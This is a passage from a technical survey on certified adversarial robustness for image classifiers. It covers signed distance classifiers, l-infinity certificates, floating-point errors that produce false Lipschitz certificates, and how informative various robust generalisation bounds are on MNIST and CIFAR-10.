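Newer smoothing results often use other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 69.8% on CIFAR-10 for an earlier method at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5. The $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius, so this guarantee is weaker than a Euclidean one at 0.5. The paper's own method makes certification almost ten times faster.

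### Certificates that equal the true distance

A single score $F$ can represent a two-class classifier, with the decision boundary at $F=0$. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant 1, then $|F(x)|$ is a certified radius. How tight this radius is depends on the score as well as the boundary. For example, in the plane, the scores $\|x\|_2-1$ and $(\|x\|_2^2-1)/4$ both have the unit circle as their boundary and Lipschitz constant 1 for inputs of norm up to 2. At a point of norm 1.5, the first certifies the true distance, 0.5, and the second only 0.3125.

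The first score is a signed distance, so its absolute value is the distance to the boundary and its sign gives the class. Classifiers designed to have this property are called signed distance classifiers. Their gradient has norm 1 wherever it exists. If we start from a point $x$ with a positive score and move against the gradient, the score falls at rate 1 and reaches zero after a distance of $F(x)$. The boundary cannot be nearer, because the Lipschitz constant is 1. The certificate therefore equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

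A network of square orthogonal layers and absolute values, with an output weight vector of length 1, also has a gradient of norm 1 wherever the gradient exists. This does not guarantee that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. For example, $F(x)=1+|x|$ on the number line has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at $x=0$, where its certificate is 1, but the score never reaches zero, so there is no boundary. Brau and colleagues therefore require the score to be smooth with a gradient of norm 1 on an open set around the boundary. The score then equals the signed distance near the boundary, though not necessarily farther away.

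An exact certificate can still be small. If the decision boundary passes close to many images, a signed distance classifier correctly outputs a short distance for each of them.

### Perturbations bounded for each pixel

Euclidean certificates become weak when the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, because converting them to $\ell_\infty$ divides the radius by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.424 becomes about 2 brightness levels out of 255, and a radius of 0.141 becomes about 0.65. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a Euclidean radius of 1 becomes 0.66 of a level. If brightness levels are whole numbers, a guarantee below one level covers no changes to the image.

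A network can instead have Lipschitz constant 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The absolute weights in each row of a layer must then sum to at most 1. The only square matrices that preserve the $\ell_\infty$ length of every vector are permutations with sign changes, which, unlike general orthogonal matrices, cannot mix pixels. A row that mixes two pixels with weights $(1/2,1/2)$ passes on the full change if both pixels change by the same amount, but none of it if they change by opposite amounts. The layers therefore lose part of the signal, and the margins shrink.

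The loss is avoidable in principle. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem that networks with sorting activations can approximate any scalar function with a given Lipschitz constant in this setting, but the theorem doesn't limit how large the network may need to be. Zhang and colleagues report that converting Euclidean smoothing guarantees can give state-of-the-art $\ell_\infty$ certificates, despite the factor of $\sqrt d$.

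### Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

The proofs behind these certificates assume real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Murray points out that a network run this way has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, no matter how close the inputs are.

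The slack in a Lipschitz certificate does not always cover such small errors. Murray searched for false certificates from the formally verified certifier of Tobler and others, which does its own calculations in exact fractions, and found them on each of three networks. They occurred at inputs very close to the decision boundary, with radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. An attack restricted to whole brightness levels found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

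An adversary who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and corrected for it in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the weight norms stay the same, so the certificates do too. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors are larger than small differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, and the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network with a similar change, it refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

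Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let $\hat g_j$ be the lead that the computer produces and $g_j$ the lead in real arithmetic, with Lipschitz constant $L_j$. Let $E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ bound the difference between them at $x$, and let $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ bound it at every input within $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\hat g_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g_j(x+\delta)-E_{\mathrm{ball}}\ \ge\ g_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\mathrm{ball}}\ \ge\ \hat g_j(x)-E_{\mathrm{ctr}}-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\mathrm{ball}} .$$

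The input is certified if the last expression is positive for every competing class. The proof goes from computer arithmetic to real arithmetic and back, so it must allow for rounding error twice.

The certifier computes the allowances by tracking the error through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by slightly more than its operator norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The certifier also checks that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

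On MNIST, the repair reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the image vector, which was about 207 times the certified radius. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters had a ratio of 35 and lost less than one percentage point. Running a copy of the CIFAR-10 network in the more precise float64 format and measuring the actual rounding error raised its certified accuracy to 27.52%. The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it has not been formally verified.

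The repaired method certified nothing in the half-precision float16 format. This is a concern for large networks trained in low precision, such as LipNeXt, which is trained in bfloat16, a format with only 8 significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding left each of 96 matrices with norm 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be 1.10, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be 10% too large.

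## How informative the bounds on robust test error are

Unlike a certificate, which covers one input, a bound on robust generalisation limits the robust risk on new data. It is the sum of the robust risk on the $m$ training examples and a limit on how much higher the robust risk on new data can be. Sulam and colleagues proved such a bound for sparse coding, and Muthukumar and Sulam for sparse local Lipschitz models. Both bounds rely on covering numbers. A covering number is the number of reference models needed for every model in the class to be close to at least one of them. Since the zero-one loss never exceeds 1, a limit above 1 is vacuous.

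### The bounds at the size of MNIST

For a loss of at most 1, the largest term in the sparse coding bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,p}{m}\,\log\frac{3m}{2\lambda(1-\eta_t)}}\,.$$

When the head computes a single score, the model has $(d+1)p$ learned weights, with $dp$ in the dictionary and $p$ in the head. Each weight multiplies the number of reference models, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to the number of weights.

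MNIST has $d=784$ pixels and $m=60{,}000$ training images. With $p=256$ atoms, $\lambda=0.2$ and an assumed restricted isometry constant of $\eta_t=0.5$, there are 200,960 weights and the logarithm is 13.7. The largest term is then 6.8, so the bound is vacuous even if the model makes no errors on the training set. This term falls below 1 only at about 3.6 million images, and the smaller terms still add to the bound.

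A ReLU network with layers of 784, 500, 500 and 10 units has 647,000 weights, not counting biases. Dividing by the 60,000 training examples and taking the square root gives 3.3, even without any logarithmic factors. Test error can't exceed 1, so a bound based on the number of parameters is uninformative for this network too.

The attacker's budget $\nu$ contributes very little to these totals. Muthukumar and Sulam reduce its contribution from order $\nu/\sqrt m$ in earlier work to order $\nu/m$. For $\nu=0.1$ and 60,000 images, ignoring constants, it falls from 0.0004 to 0.000002. This improves the theory, but the bound is still uninformative because its largest term is 6.8.

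### Rademacher bounds and frozen features

Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the training inputs. Bounds based on it can avoid counting weights. In the simplest case, the labels are $y=\pm1$, the score is $w\cdot x$, and both $\|x\|_2\le1$ and $\|w\|_2\le B$. The worst Euclidean attack lowers the signed score to

$$y\,w\cdot x-\nu\|w\|_2 .$$

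The first part has Rademacher complexity at most $B/\sqrt m$. The second part is the same for every example, so it can match the random signs only to the extent that they fail to balance, which adds at most $\nu B/(2\sqrt m)$. For the margin loss with threshold $\gamma$, the robust risk then exceeds its training value by at most

$$\frac{2B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\Big(1+\frac{\nu}{2}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

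with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $B=10$, $\gamma=1$, $\nu=0.1$, 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 0.092, which is informative.

If the attacker may instead change every pixel by up to $\nu$, the score can fall by as much as $\nu\|w\|_1$, which can be as large as $\nu B\sqrt d$, so the number of pixels $d$ now matters. For $\nu=0.01$ the limit becomes 0.099. Limiting $\|w\|_1$ directly would remove the factor $\sqrt d$. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) for the general result that robust generalisation bounds must depend on dimension unless one assumes additional structure.

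The calculation also applies to a linear head on frozen features. Suppose the feature map does not depend on these $m$ examples, has Lipschitz constant $L$, and outputs vectors of norm at most 1. An attack then lowers the signed score by at most $L\nu\|w\|_2$, so the formula with $L\nu$ in place of $\nu$ bounds the robust risk, provided that the training loss also uses the lowered score. With $L=1$ the limit is again 0.092. Most of the difference between 0.092 and 6.8 comes from learning the features on the same examples.

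For deep networks that learn every layer, the bounds again depend on the norms of the layers. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, reports that two earlier bounds scale as $\nu\prod_k\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is an upper bound on the operator norm of layer $k$. With ten layers and every $\beta_k = 2$, the product multiplies the bound by 1,024.

### Unfolding networks under attack

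Each layer of an unfolding network carries out one step of an iterative algorithm, and the network learns some of the algorithm's matrices. Kouni studies one that reconstructs images from noisy measurements, with one measurement for every four pixels. Its layers apply soft thresholding, as does the iterative algorithm that Sulam and colleagues used to approximate the Lasso code during training. All $L$ layers share one learned matrix with $N$ rows and one column per pixel.

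Kouni bounds the gap between training and test error under attack at a rate of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N L\log(1+\nu)}{m}}\,.$$

This grows much more slowly with depth than a product of norms. The proof shows that changing the matrix changes the output by at most a factor exponential in $L$ and linear in $\nu$, and the covering argument takes the logarithm of that factor. However, the simplified rate cannot hold for small $\nu$, because it is zero at $\nu=0$, where a gap can still exist. The logarithm should give $L+\log(1+\nu)$ instead of $L\log(1+\nu)$.

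Kouni's experiments on CIFAR-10 used greyscale images of 1,024 pixels and a matrix with ten times as many rows as columns. The leading factor in the full theorem is $\sqrt{N/m}$, where $N$ is the number of matrix entries and $m$ is the number of training images. With 50,000 training images, it equals 14.5. The measured gaps for ten layers ranged from $0.18\times10^{-4}$ at $\nu=0.01$ to $1.16\times10^{-4}$ at $\nu=1$. The bound therefore appears to be too large by several orders of magnitude, although the comparison is rough because the theorem has further constants that depend on the size of the images.

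Between those two budgets, the published rate rises by a factor of 8.3 and the measured gap by a factor of 6.4. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, the measured gap rises by a factor of 27. The match Kouni reports between theory and experiment is therefore loose. Kouni also found that test errors fell as $N$ increased, while the bound rises with $\sqrt N$. These results are compatible because test error can fall even if the gap grows, but the bound does not explain the improvement.

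This bound is limited as a result about robust risk because it concerns reconstruction error, not classification, and covers only a one-step gradient attack. Tests with a ten-step attack gave similar curves, but the proof does not cover that attack.

### Compression and sparse weights

A network that can be described with few bits belongs to a small class, and a small class needs only a weak correction for having chosen the best member. Suppose the 647,000-weight network keeps only $k$ non-zero weights, each stored in 8 bits. There are at most $(647{,}000\,e/k)^k\cdot256^k$ such networks. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between average training loss and expected loss, and adding up the failure probabilities extends the guarantee to all of them:

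$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(647{,}000\,e/k)+8k\ln2+\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}\,.$$

At 99% confidence and 60,000 examples, this is 1.29 for 20,000 weights, 0.69 for 5,000 and 0.33 for 1,000.

The argument only requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1, so it holds for the robust zero-one loss with any budget $\nu$. The attack affects only the training error, which must be the compressed network's worst-case error or an upper bound on it from certificates. Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019) use sparsity-based compression to bound adversarial risk. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, point out that an earlier compression bound for ordinary error is limited because it applies to the compressed network, not to the original.

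Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, bound ordinary error without rounding the weights. For a network of $L$ layers with $k$ non-zero weights in total, their bound grows as $\sqrt{Lk/m}$, apart from logarithms and smaller terms. For the three-layer MNIST network, this square root is 5.7 if all the weights are non-zero, and it falls below 1 only if fewer than 20,000 of them (about 3%) are non-zero.

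Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Nong and Ledent also treat approximate sparsity. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they handle with norms. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two for each layer, and one can choose it after training to get the smallest bound.

Nong and Ledent tested their bounds on CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights. The new bounds were much tighter than those from plain parameter counting and increased less with width. However, the plotted values omit logarithmic factors, and they acknowledge that the bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale". For eight layers and 50,000 images, $\sqrt{Lk/m}$ is below 1 only if the network has fewer than 6,250 non-zero weights. At a width of 1,000,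 the fully connected layers alone have more than three million weights.

### A PAC-Bayes bound based on inactive neurons

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moves a distribution over networks from a prior, which is fixed without using the training examples that enter the bound. The distribution after training, called the posterior, is often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and the prior is small compared with the number $m$ of these examples, the average risk of networks drawn from the posterior is close to their average risk on the examples. This also holds for robust losses. Bounding the risk of the trained network itself also requires showing that small random changes to its weights leave its predictions nearly unchanged.

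In their 2023 paper, Muthukumar and Sulam use stable inactive neurons to show this. They look for neurons that stay off when the weights change by a relative amount $\varepsilon$ per layer. For $K$ hidden layers, their bound on ordinary test error has the form

$$\text{low-margin share}+2K\,(\text{unstable share})+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{m}}\right).$$

The low-margin share is the fraction of training examples whose margin is below a threshold. The unstable share is the fraction of training examples for which some layer has too few neurons safely off. The notation $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors and constants.

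The last term does not contain the product of the layer norms. That product still affects the margin threshold, but there it can at most raise the low-margin share to 1. The bound also replaces each layer's full width with a number based on its active neurons. If 100 of 1,000 neurons may be active in each of two neighbouring layers, the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 10 for the same weights and $\varepsilon$. An earlier PAC-Bayes bound, by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), grew without limit as any neuron approached its switching point. Leaving out the neurons that are nearly on removes this problem, as it does for certificates.

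Muthukumar and Sulam's bound is loose if $\varepsilon$ is too large or too small. The margin threshold is $4\big((1+\varepsilon)^{K+1}-1\big)$ times a bound on the size of the scores, and no margin can exceed twice that bound. With one hidden layer, any $\varepsilon$ above 0.22 therefore makes the first term 1. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the last term large, because the KL divergence grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

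Muthukumar and Sulam tested networks with 100 to 1,000 hidden neurons on MNIST. They describe the bound as "close to 1" when the prior is centred on zero weights. At 100 neurons, the bound became non-vacuous when they centred the prior on a network trained on 5% of the data. They say their search over settings was probably suboptimal and expect that optimising the bound directly would tighten it.

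The value for the zero prior is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Even at $\varepsilon=0.22$, the first layer alone makes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}$ at least 3.9 for 55,000 images. A plotted value near 1 would require a much smaller hidden constant or a cap on the plot. With the other prior, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}$ is below 1 only if the whole first weight matrix moved by less than about a quarter of the norm of its longest row. The guarantee then covers a network close to the one trained on 5% of the data. Testing that earlier network on the other 95% of the images would determine its error to within 0.007 at 99% confidence.

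Muthukumar and Sulam also measured how much of each network could remain active. Wider networks had a smaller active share, and the effect was strongest for small weight changes. They show the distribution of this share at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, where the last term is below 1 only if the first layer moved from its prior by about 0.0001 times the norm of its longest row. The measured sparsity is therefore weak evidence about the bound at useful settings.

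The theorem does not cover attacks, but an extension to robust error looks possible because the theorem's main lemma allows the input and the weights to change together. For inputs of norm 1, two weight matrices and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the lemma uses a relative change of $1.05^2-1\approx0.10$. An attack with $\nu=0.1$ raises this to $1.1\times1.05^2-1\approx0.21$. The extension would therefore need larger margins and more stable neurons, and the existing bound barely succeeds even without an attack.

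### Smoothness and distance to the boundary

A bound can instead ignore the architecture and use only the fact that the model is Lipschitz. More and colleagues analyse all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ and values between $-1$ and 1, under squared loss. Their upper bound on the complexity of the robust losses contains the factor $m^{-1/d}$. For MNIST this factor is $60{,}000^{-1/784}\approx0.986$, and halving it would take $10^{236}$ times as many images. A Lipschitz constant is enough to certify one input, but without further structure it gives almost no information about new inputs in high dimension.

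More and colleagues connect this to the law of robustness of Bubeck and Sellke (2021), which shows that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the label given the input, and $\hat R$ the ordinary training error. A perturbation within the budget changes the output by at most $L\nu$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\nu)^2$. The expected loss on new data is at least $\sigma^2$ for every model. Hence

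$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\nu\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the correct labels are $\pm1$ and a random 10% of them are flipped, so $\sigma^2=0.36$. A model that fits every training label and has $L\nu=0.3$ has a gap of at least 0.27, so no valid bound for this model can be lower than that, however it is proved.

They then ask how large $L$ must be for a model to fit below the noise level. Over the whole class, the required $L$ is still of the known order $m^{1/d}$, which is 1.014 for MNIST. For models with small robust loss, it also depends on $\nu$. The second result applies only if the training error is below $\sigma^2$ by more than $2C\,m^{-1/d}$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant that depends on $d$. Since $\sigma^2$ is at most 1, this condition cannot hold for MNIST unless $C$ is below 0.51.

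von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, keep the number of parameters in the bound and add the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary. Their main term for ordinary error is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\sqrt c}{S}\sqrt{\frac{P}{m d}}\,,$$

where $P$ is roughly the number of parameters and $c$ describes how strongly the data distribution concentrates. Every model in the class must have an average distance of at least $S$. A mean certified radius on fresh inputs gives a lower estimate of this distance for a particular model.

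For the 647,000-weight network with $c=1$, $S=0.2$ and the unknown constant set to 1, the term is 0.59, so the bound could be informative. The improvement over 3.3 depends on the factor $d$ in the denominator, which comes from assuming isoperimetry. This assumption requires any smooth function of the input to be nearly constant over most of the distribution. Gaussian data satisfy it, but images may vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels. With 15 effective dimensions, the term rises to 4.2.

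### Comparison with a held-out test set

A fresh test set gives a much simpler bound. Take $n$ inputs that played no part in building the model, and subtract the certified accuracy at radius $\nu$ from 1. The expected value of this certified error is at least the robust error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}\ \le\ \text{certified error on the test set}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}\,.$$

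For 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the added term is 0.015. It does not depend on the number of weights, the depth, the dimension or $\nu$. With only the 200 images on which Sulam and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the term is still just 0.11, compared with 6.8 from the training-set bound.

| Method | Attacks covered | Main dependence | Size of the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering bound for sparse coding | all within the budget | number of weights | 6.8 on MNIST |
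| Rademacher bound for a head on frozen features | all within the budget | norm of the head, $L\nu$ | 0.092 in the example |
| Counting 5,000 weights of 8 bits | all within the budget | bits needed to describe the network | 0.69 on MNIST |
| Nong and Ledent | none | depth times non-zero weights | below 1 only under 20,000 weights in the example |
| Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023 | none | active neurons, distance from the prior | total bound below 1 at width 100 with a data-dependent prior |
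| Kouni | one-step gradient attack | matrix entries, depth, $\log(1+\nu)$ | leading factor 14.5 on CIFAR-10 |
| von Berg and colleagues | none | weights, distance to the boundary | 0.59 under favourable assumptions |
| 10,000 fresh test inputs | all within the budget | number of test inputs | 0.015 |

The held-out bound can still be loose because certified error may be much higher than robust error. The largest LipNeXt model has a certified error of 18.3% at radius 0.141 on the CIFAR-10 test images. If those images had played no part in developing the model, its robust error would be at most 19.8% with 99% confidence. But researchers have used this test set for years. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 finished models must raise the margin added to certified error from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points to keep the same confidence. This correction doesn't cover developers who design new models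 after looking at earlier test results, but collecting new test images would solve that problem.

### Explanation and guidance for training

A training-set bound lets developers train on every example they have, but they can usually set aside 10,000 images for testing with little loss. A stronger reason to use such bounds is that they might explain why a model generalises and suggest how to train a better one.

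A bound that depends only on the architecture explains little about why a network generalizes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that standard networks can fit random labels. With ten equally likely labels, such a network has no training errors but is wrong on 90% of new data. A bound that holds for every data distribution must cover this case, so it has to be at least 0.9 even when the same architecture is trained on correct labels. To explain why the network trained on correct labels does better, a bound has to use something that differs between the two networks.

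The evidence is against one candidate, the norms of the trained weights. von Berg and colleagues cite a study of more than forty complexity measures in which many norm-based measures did not correlate with generalisation, or correlated negatively. Distance to the decision boundary was among the few that correlated consistently. von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of increasing width to at least 99% training accuracy. Average distance to the boundary and test accuracy both rose with width, but weight norms did not follow this pattern.

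This supports distance as part of an explanation, but correlation across widths does not establish that a larger distance causes better generalisation. The distances were also estimated by attacks, which give upper bounds. A second measure divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant from ECLipsE, which returned values that were too low in other tests. The CIFAR-10 networks without convolutions reached only about 50% test accuracy, so their gap was close to 0.5 and no valid bound on it could have been small.

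The sparse coding bound gives almost no reason to adjust $\eta_t$ or $\lambda$ in training, because both appear only inside a logarithm. Lowering $\eta_t$ from 0.5 to 0.1 by making the atoms more nearly orthogonal reduces the bound's largest term from 6.8 to 6.6, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces it from 6.8 to 6.7. The certificate is much more sensitive to both. The same change in $\eta_t$ enlarges the radius allowed by the margin by 34%, and the change in $\lambda$ raises the cap on the radius by 50%, if the margin and the encoder gap increase proportionally. A developer choosing a penalty on the dictionary can therefore learn more from certified accuracy on a validation set than from the generalisation bound.
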